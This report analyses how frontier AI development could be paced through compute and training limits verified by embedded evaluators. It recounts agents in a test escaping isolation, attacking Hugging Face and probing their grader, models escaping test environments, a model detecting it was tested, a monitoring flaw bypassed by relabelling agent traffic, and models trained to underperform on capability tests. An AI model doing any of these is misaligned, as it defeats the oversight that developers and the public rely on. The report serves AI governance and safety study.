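# How verified evaluator access can make limits on AI compute and training workable

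## What pacing means and why it came to depend on outside evaluators

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, without necessarily stopping their development. A small number of companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Pacing won wide support inside these companies during 2026, largely because their own models had begun to do much of the work of building the next ones, but agreement on the details has lagged well behind. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the trouble with getting pacing done is that "no one knows what that means".

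A pacing rule slows, pauses or sets conditions on AI development once a specified quantity or finding triggers it. Such a rule needs verification, meaning evidence of compliance that does not rely on the developer's word. Most of that evidence is on the developer's computers, so pacing proposals have come to rely on embedded evaluators, who are members of an independent organisation working inside an AI company for a period, with access to its staff and systems.

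### How companies make a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network works through an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to predict the text better. Companies track progress at this stage with a figure called the pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that this figure measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Kaplan says the model learns at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. The pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage.

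Both stages consume compute, the processing done by AI chips. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed regulating developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would cover only those developers who also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

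Compute predicts the results of pretraining better than those of reinforcement learning. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pointed out to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that public data had long shown how the loss improves across many orders of magnitude of compute, while nobody had published a comparable law for reinforcement learning. An outsider who knew exactly how many operations a company had used could therefore make a fair guess at what pretraining had produced, but a much poorer one at what reinforcement learning had added.

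Companies then usually use a trained model internally before releasing it to customers. This internal deployment includes AI research itself. Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the company's end-to-end serving costs by 20%, as the software developer Willison noted on his weblog. If AI systems take over building more capable successors, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation shortens the time needed to develop the next. Release to customers is the last stage, and a company may skip it.

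Development can slow at any of these points, and in 2026 companies tried all of them. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment (how well a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions), according to a 30 November post by Amodei reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI suspended its biggest training run for a few weeks during the summer. Accounts differ on why. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points to the hacking skill of a new model named Astra, whereas SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* connects the suspension with an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. During internal deployment, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Both companies have also held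 back releases.

### Pacing, pausing and delaying a release

A delayed release is the easiest of these measures for the public to notice, but it may do the least to slow the frontier. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI split the rollout of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after US officials found that it had capabilities similar to those behind the Anthropic restrictions. Customers had to wait, but a company can still use a finished, unreleased model to help develop the next one. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, came close to recommending this in September when he wrote that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes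 Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases does not address worries about recursive self-improvement, and it leaves outsiders knowing less about how far the frontier has moved.

A pause stops the building of more capable models altogether, at least for a time. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before. In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law of this kind, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to SMARTmania, the bill would outlaw superhuman AI and suspend work on advanced models until the United States had a new federal regulator. Companies that evaded the ban would face dissolution, and individuals would face up to twenty years in prison.

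Leicht objects that a pause halts progress only for developers to resume later from a worse position. He defines pacing as choosing how fast development goes: faster while security and resilience look adequate, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing means developers give themselves long enough to make their models safe and leave time "for third party evaluators to confirm this"; it does not mean halting training or technical progress. By this definition, a company that slowed down in private, where nobody could confirm it, would not quite be pacing.

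The line between pacing and pausing is less sharp than either writer suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, the simplest of which is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models. A pause of a few weeks with a stated condition for resuming lowers the average speed of progress, so it works as a pacing rule. The Sanders–Casar bill also sets a condition, but meeting it could take years.

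In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out that it was not. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. He is right to ask, because a reliable way to check that rivals have stopped should change the mind of someone who opposes a pause only because rivals would carry on, but it need not change the mind of someone who thinks the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger.

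### From the employees' letter to a three-step plan

Two events in July 2026 gave the idea its present form. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. These figures come from La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026). The agents also looked for ways to deceive the system grading them, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated their conduct. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own security tests, SMARTmania reports, and found three cases in which its models had got out of the test environment and into other organisations'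 real systems.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* counted 1,224 signatures the next day. Willison gives 1,324, presumably because people kept signing. Notebookcheck reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter. Amodei and Kaplan signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies.

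The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, published by The Decoder, stressed that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. They left open when anyone should use the tools to slow development.

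Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why people who run AI companies would petition a government for this instead of simply slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defect than that both do. Each week that one company holds back, Rodriguez explains, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its own rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A company's promise to slow down changes its rivals' incentives only if they can tell whether it is keeping that promise.

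Amodei took up the theme in September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He writes that in 2023 he saw little sense in slowing AI, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the failures that researchers need to study, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its own successors. And the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.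 He offers no calculation to support that interval.

His plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded third-party evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.
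2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls the use of outside evaluators "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. The other two steps depend on governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption, because competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking the law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says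 that agreement with China would rise through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Infobae's writer objected that the only thing Anthropic committed to do alone was to let others watch it, which does not slow development. This is a fair description of September, since having evaluators on site slows nothing down by itself. The case for starting with evaluator access is that a limit agreed later would do little without someone in place to check it.

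By the end of November Anthropic had also delayed pretraining by six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had meanwhile released four frontier models since mid-October, as Freedom Bunker observes. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would rule out full recursive self-improvement, and further rules would pace the frontier as a whole. The proposal would turn evaluator access from a voluntary pledge into a legal duty. A White House accord signed between the pledge and the essay had advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei wanted legislation because, in a line thezvi quotes, "no one should trust self-regulation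 by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### What outsiders can see, and what they cannot

The delay to Anthropic's pretraining illustrates the problem, because a competitor has no obvious way to know that the run has not already begun. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre training a successor model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The same commentary compares this with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other states could detect them from a distance, but not underground, where they could not. Amodei's own model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the US–Soviet agreements that capped missiles, but satellites can count missiles and cannot measure a rate of self-improvement.

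Limits on inputs look attractive because chips and data centres are physical things, and an outsider can establish something about how many a company has, if not about what they are doing. But a company can comply with such a limit and still advance. It might find algorithms that get more out of the same number of operations, or shift its effort from a stage of training that the rule covers to one that it does not. Amodei concedes in his September essay that input limits may be "gameable", The New Indian Express reports. In its June framework, Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall over time, and proposes to move eventually from compute thresholds to thresholds based on capability.

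Rules about training practice, or about the model itself, address the danger more directly. A waiting period, during which researchers promise not to put a new model to work, bears directly on whether AI is building AI. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. But a company's staff compute the loss on its own machines, and only its internal records show whether researchers kept to a waiting period, so checking compliance with such rules requires access inside the company.

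The claim to test, then, is that verified access for independent evaluators can make limits on AI compute and training workable, because it lets them inspect the things that matter most and that nobody can check from outside. There are already reasons to doubt this. thezvi thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Access may also fail to change what a company does. Rodriguez recounts that Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released the model even after the testers told the company they could not say whether it was safe.

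## Choosing what a pacing rule measures

Proposals for pacing rules differ mainly in what they measure. Some limit an input, usually compute. Some govern the process, such as how a company trains its models and which models its researchers may use. Others act on a property of the model, such as its score on capability tests, or cap the company's risk as judged by an assessor. Inputs are the easiest for outsiders to observe but the weakest indicator of danger. Assessed risk tracks danger most closely, but it also depends most on the assessor's judgement.

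About a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published four options that cover most of this range: a pause, required shares of compute, a delay before researchers may use new models, and a risk ceiling. The group would introduce them roughly in that order, because the early ones need less preparation, but would use only one of the two middle options.

### Why a cap on training compute leaks

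The simplest input rule limits the number of operations a company may use to train a model. An auditor has to establish how many operations went into each model. The company's records show this, and a cloud provider or counters on the chips might confirm it. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

Researchers account for better algorithms and data by using effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from those improvements. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, adopting it triples a developer's effective compute.

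According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Spending suggests that growth is continuing at about this rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists November findings that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and each dollar buys about 49% more chip performance every year. Together, these figures imply that the compute each company buys is growing 4.5x to 6x a year, though this covers all uses, not just training.

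A common estimate is that efficiency grows 3x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached that figure from the falling price of running models, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. With training compute growing 5x a year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15x, or 3.9 doublings. If a rule freezes training compute, effective compute still grows 3x a year, or 1.6 doublings. Doublings are the fairer measure because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. On these figures, even a perfectly enforced freeze leaves about 40% of the yearly doublings in place.

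The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure:

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute, no cap | Effective compute, training compute frozen | Doublings per year, no cap | Doublings per year, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 2x | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 3x | 15x | 3x | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 6x | 30x | 6x | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 10x | 50x | 10x | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 50x | 250x | 50x | 8.0 | 5.6 |

The 6x figure is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and then tried to separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods. For this they needed families of models that a developer had trained by the same recipe at several sizes, and they found three, all versions of Meta's Llama. The three families gave efficiency gains of 4x, 5x and 20x a year,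 with an overall uncertainty range of 1x to 50x. The less extra compute seems to help within a family, the more of the frontier's progress the method attributes to algorithms. On their scale, the frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year and would rise by about 0.3 with compute fixed, which is slightly more than half as fast.

Epoch AI's essay on the subject estimates 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though this is a guess that its author says could change from day to day. A freeze would remove most of the growth if the true figure is 2x, but less than a third if it is 50x.

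A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time at catching developers behind the frontier, because they can reach the same capability with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of the period, in 2022. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, about 1,000 would be enough two years later. The rate may be much higher for developers catching up to an existing capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall guess of 20x, with an interval of 2x to 200x. To keep catching the same capability, a regulator would have to lower Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24 within two years at 3x, and far lower at 20x. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that dangerous training runs would eventually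 fit on small clusters that nobody monitors.

These calculations assume that efficiency would keep improving at its old rate under a freeze. Progress would probably slow, because researchers test new methods by training models with them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the compute used to develop such innovations had grown about 2.5x a year. A cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His data may understate the compute that innovation takes, since they cover published successes and leave out failed experiments, later tests at scale and unpublished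 work at closed companies. If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a strict cap would then matter more.

Another reason to expect a freeze to slow efficiency gains is that some methods help more as training runs get bigger. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3x as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the apparent gains would have been much smaller had compute not grown. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below a frontier run. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities recently improved during a year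 with little growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A long freeze would most likely cut progress by more than the table suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

Developers could also exploit the usual method of counting training compute. A company can use a large existing model to produce training data for a new one, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to produce that data. A cap on each training run would need to include it.

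### Rules on how a company divides its compute

A required split of compute applies to the whole company rather than to individual training runs. The AI Futures Project's pause is the extreme case, in which all compute either serves outside customers or sits idle. An auditor only has to confirm that no compute is being used to train or improve a model. Companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The pause would also halt safety research that needs compute. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a variant that gives the freed compute to safety work, but then someone has to confirm that the work is really about safety.

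The second option sets minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project would have auditors with extensive internal access check the figures, though it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh. The auditors would need to look beyond the totals, because a "customer" could be a contractor that uses the model to generate training data and sells the results back, or the company could train on the logs of its ordinary users. The proposal therefore bars companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data.

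Safety research is harder to police, because much research serves both safety and capability and the company understands its own work better than any regulator. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish whatever they do with that share, including the code. A company that used it for capability research would then be paying for work that its competitors could use. But researchers who know that everything will be published may avoid working on the company's latest systems, which most need study. The group suggests starting at about 5%, allowing some redactions, and raising the share once the arrangement seems to produce more safety than capability.

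A minimum share also becomes less effective as total compute grows. In Gan's scenario, a company starts with half its compute in capability research, and its total compute doubles every six months. The two minimums would cut the research share from 50% to 5%, but after about 20 months, 5% of the larger total would equal the original half. The company would then be doing as much capability research as before the rule, despite having complied throughout. A lasting slowdown would need minimums that rise over time or an additional absolute limit. The AI Futures Project wants the government to adjust the shares as it measures capabilities, so enforcing this input rule well also requires testing the company's unreleased models. It concedes that fixed shares would provide most of their extra time early on, when models are weaker and the time is less valuable.

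### Rules on how research is done

Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research and development only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the same kind of rule, but about a twentieth as long. A wait slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. The public would probably get to use each model before the company's own researchers did. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will barely slow research.

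To enforce this rule, an auditor must be able to see what a company's newest models are doing and decide whether a given task counts as AI research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but a company could mislabel other work to qualify for them. The rule must also define when a model has "finished" training, or a company could keep improving a nine-month-old model and claim its original date. The rule limits which models researchers use but not how many copies they run, so a company with growing compute could make up some of the loss by running more copies of older models.

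A stricter process rule would restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats this as a way to fill the gap left by compute limits, and it lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance. Their feasibility depends partly on how few people can advance the frontier and how much compute they need to test their ideas. Automating the research would make the small number of specialists less helpful, because inspectors can track a small group of people more easily than AI systems doing the same work.

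### Rules on the model itself

A capability threshold takes effect when a model can do something specified, whether the company got there with more chips, better data or a better algorithm, so it covers gains that a compute cap misses. The observer must be able to test internal models, including those the company never plans to release. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, with some private tests to make it harder to game. The project would use the score mainly to adjust other rules, but it also mentions banning the use of any model above a set score for AI research.

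The obvious way to evade a rule based on capability tests is to train a model to underperform on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors review the company's work for signs that it trained the model to underperform. How far capability tests can be trusted is a large question, but even without deliberate underperformance, scores take time to reveal a change. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress two to three months after it began, and their method raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of cases where nothing had changed. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation, which seems right, because a rule that automatically stopped a company on such a signal would often do so when progress had not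 sped up.

Measurements can also disagree. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, note that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested its Mythos models had set a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August. A company and its regulator could each cite a respectable measure and disagree about whether the rule applied, so they would need to agree beforehand on the tests and on who runs them. Capability is also only part of the danger, and a threshold based on it would treat two equally capable models the same even if one were badly controlled.

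### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option, which it considers the best if done well, would limit the existential risk that each company may create, for example to 1% a month. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether it complied. A company could earn the right to move faster by making its systems safer. It might choose an algorithm that needs ten times as much compute but is easier to oversee, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved. None of the other rules directly rewards such choices.

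The AI Futures Project derives the 1% from an example. It supposes that getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut that chance to 40%. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% comes to about 1% a month for each company. If the regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same 40% would come to about 0.6% a month each. The group itself calls the threshold enormously high and compares it with the US aviation limit on catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight-hour.

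Gan asks whether a company could keep such a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule, and finds that the answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. In his scenario the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so the company must halve the danger nearly six times. With all its compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months for all its work, the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the permitted year. If safety research proved less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no schedule could satisfy both limits. The exact percentage means little, because his inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms. Whatever the true figure, choosing a ceiling over a required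 split of compute means giving up a fairly predictable pace of development in order to fix the level of risk, which a split leaves unknown.

The rule would then depend on the assessors' judgement. METR's risk report on the companies contains no numerical estimates of the kind this rule requires. Companies would press assessors to find low numbers, and could lower their near-term risk while neglecting research whose benefits come only later. A government could also press assessors to punish a company it disliked, and it would be much harder to prove that a judgement was biased than to expose a miscount of chips.

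### The Institute for Progress's conditional rule

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, propose a rule that would take effect only when a company crosses a threshold. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. The government would encourage a company that crossed one to move staff and compute out of that research. The company could use them to spread existing AI more widely, by serving customers and building applications, or to make further automation safer, by working on the models or on society's defences.

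The destinations resemble the AI Futures Project's two minimum shares, but the proposals differ in timing and scope. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI fully automates coding, and wants companies to try moderate versions now. The Institute for Progress does not think automation yet justifies intervention, would act only on the riskiest research, and says capabilities might still improve much faster under its rule than they do today. It hopes concrete thresholds will let people with different forecasts agree, since someone who expects no dangerous acceleration can accept a limit they expect nobody to reach.

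The Institute leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which would write guidelines with advice from companies and evaluators. Until it does, companies have no rule to comply with. Enforcing one would require evidence on how much research companies delegate to AI, how often humans review it, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and where compute goes. US law requires companies to disclose almost none of this. The Institute wants them to publish these figures voluntarily and explicitly opposes a legal mandate. That is hard to reconcile with using the figures as a trigger, because a company close to the threshold would decide for itself how much to reveal. Evaluators inside the company could supply the missing evidence. They would also have to track where the resources went afterwards, because some applications, such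 as a better coding assistant for customers, also speed up AI research.

The AI Futures Project ranks the access an auditor might have, from public information, through answers to set questions and permission to run benchmarks, to employee-level access, a place inside the company, and devices that monitor traffic on a data centre's network. The rules make very different demands on that scale:

| Rule | What someone must establish | Access needed | How a company could comply and still advance |
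|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Operations used for each model, including work by other models to produce its data | Compute records, with checks from cloud providers or hardware | Better algorithms and data |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves a model | Compute records and a view of what is running | Stockpile data beforehand; make existing models more efficient |
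| Minimum shares for customers and safety | What each workload is for, and that safety work is published | Employee-level access to workloads and contracts; the public can check publications | Buy back data from "customers"; let total compute grow |
| Research only with older models | Which models researchers use, and for what | Employee-level access to activity records | Relabel research as exempt work; run more copies of older models |
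| Capability threshold | What the strongest internal model can do | Permission to test unreleased models, and training records to detect deliberate underperformance | Train models to score badly |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Capability, alignment, security and the company's plans together | Employee-level access for several assessors over a long period | Press assessors for low estimates; neglect long-term safety |
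| Conditional shift of resources | Whether research has crossed a threshold, then where staff and compute went | Employee-level access before and after the trigger | Withhold warning signs; call research an application |

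## Setting the terms of evaluator access

Most pacing rules can only work if an evaluator has employee-level access, but nobody has settled what that includes. It could mean a desk and a list of approved people to talk to, or permission to open any log in the company and question whoever wrote it. An evaluator with only the first kind of access can give the company useful advice, but cannot assure the public that the company kept to a limit.

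*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) set out terms for evaluator access in September 2026, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges. Most of the team comes from GovAI, an AI policy institute. Employees' access to information varies enormously, so the paper ties evaluators' access to that of particular employees, either the staff who assess the same risks for the company or its senior alignment researchers. Evaluators would get relevant information by default, and a company would have to give them a specific reason for refusing a request.

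### What an evaluator has to see, ask, test and publish

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly sent questions to a model remotely, through the kind of interface that customers' software uses. Such testing shows how a model responds, but very little about how the company uses it. In March 2026, METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing a single setting could give an agent's traffic a different label and let it escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug, which had left some agents unmonitored, within a day of hearing about it.

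Evaluators also need the company's records, such as agent logs, incident reports and the results of its own safety assessments, so that they can compare what the company claims with what its systems do. They need to talk to staff too, and Charnock and colleagues list interviews, questionnaires, meetings and internal messaging channels such as Slack as ways to do so. Staff know about practices that nobody has written down, so an evaluator who can approach them directly is more likely to notice when the official account leaves something out. Staff may still censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations to places evaluators cannot access.

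The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates confirmatory assessments, which examine whether a company's own tests support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. A pacing rule needs some robustness assessments, because a company that wanted to hide a breach would presumably choose tests that did not reveal it. Evaluators must also be able to test again after a fix. After OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the model's final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

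Companies change their models, tools and monitoring so often that the findings of a three-week visit soon go out of date. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with periodic visits only as a stopgap. They also consider unannounced checks, which are standard in nuclear safeguards and food inspection. These would suit some pacing rules well, since a company that knew the inspection dates could schedule forbidden work between visits.

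The paper recommends publishing a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluators would say whether any deletion affected their conclusions. So far, companies have had varying degrees of control over what is published. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of a June post about GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. No company had a right of approval over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated there that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can use a redacted report if someone who saw the full version gives them that assurance.

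The contract should also protect the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and guarantee that confidentiality terms do not override whistleblowing rights. Serious findings would go first to a named senior employee, then to the board if the response was inadequate. METR's report on its work at Anthropic describes no such formal route, though one would have mattered if Anthropic had declined to fix anything.

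Most of this advice concerns agent monitoring, agent restrictions, and model alignment. Pacing appears in an appendix, as one row in a table of other possible uses. Embedded evaluators could check compliance with capability-based checkpoints, or with limits on training and inference compute, deployment, or the internal use of AI to speed up AI development. The reason given is that pacing commitments may impose very specific technical constraints, so a checker would need access to the relevant systems and records, and to the technical staff who implement the constraints.

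The entry gives no procedure, and pacing would require extending the paper's main recommendation, that evaluators get the same access as a company's risk-assessment staff, in two ways. Those staff may have no reason to see how the company divides its chips between projects, in which case evaluators would need the same access as the people who schedule training runs. The appendix makes a similar point about training practices, which would require evaluators to work closely with the whole capabilities team.

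The other difficulty is completeness. To confirm that a company stayed under a limit, an evaluator has to know that nothing relevant happened elsewhere, such as on another cluster or with an undisclosed model. This is harder than looking for a flaw in a monitoring system, where finding one is enough. Access to a few agreed models over a few agreed months is a reasonable way to look for flaws, but the company could still break a limit outside what the evaluator can see.

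### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and banking offers much practical experience. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable office in the bank, their own workstations and read-only access to its systems. Some senior US examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

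Companies worry mainly that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. Evaluators can address much of this worry by working on company laptops, leaving their notes on the premises and accepting a waiting period before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that, under strict enough terms, evaluators might in some respects pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

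AI evaluators have less power than bank examiners. Bank examiners enter under a statute, and the bank cannot make them leave. They report to an agency that can give the bank orders, so their findings can have an effect without being made public. AI evaluators enter under a contract negotiated with the company, and they have no regulator to report to. Pressure on the company therefore has to come mostly from publication, which is why the redaction terms matter so much.

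### What investigators could learn after the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much evaluators can learn when their access begins only after something has gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026, having planned for two. CNBC (2026) reported that METR's team was two employees and a contractor. The investigators used records of what the agents had written and done to establish the size of the swarm, its unauthorised communications and the number of agents that took part in the attack. They also identified a motive, as many of the agents' actions seemed aimed at working out how the test's automatic scorer operated.

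According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved, so they could not test that explanation by changing the conditions and rerunning the agents. They also could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from data sets that OpenAI supplied, asked how OpenAI had built them, and obtained a fuller set of transcripts when the original set proved limited. Because there was so much material, they gave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account, apart from an agreed description of the scope and terms.

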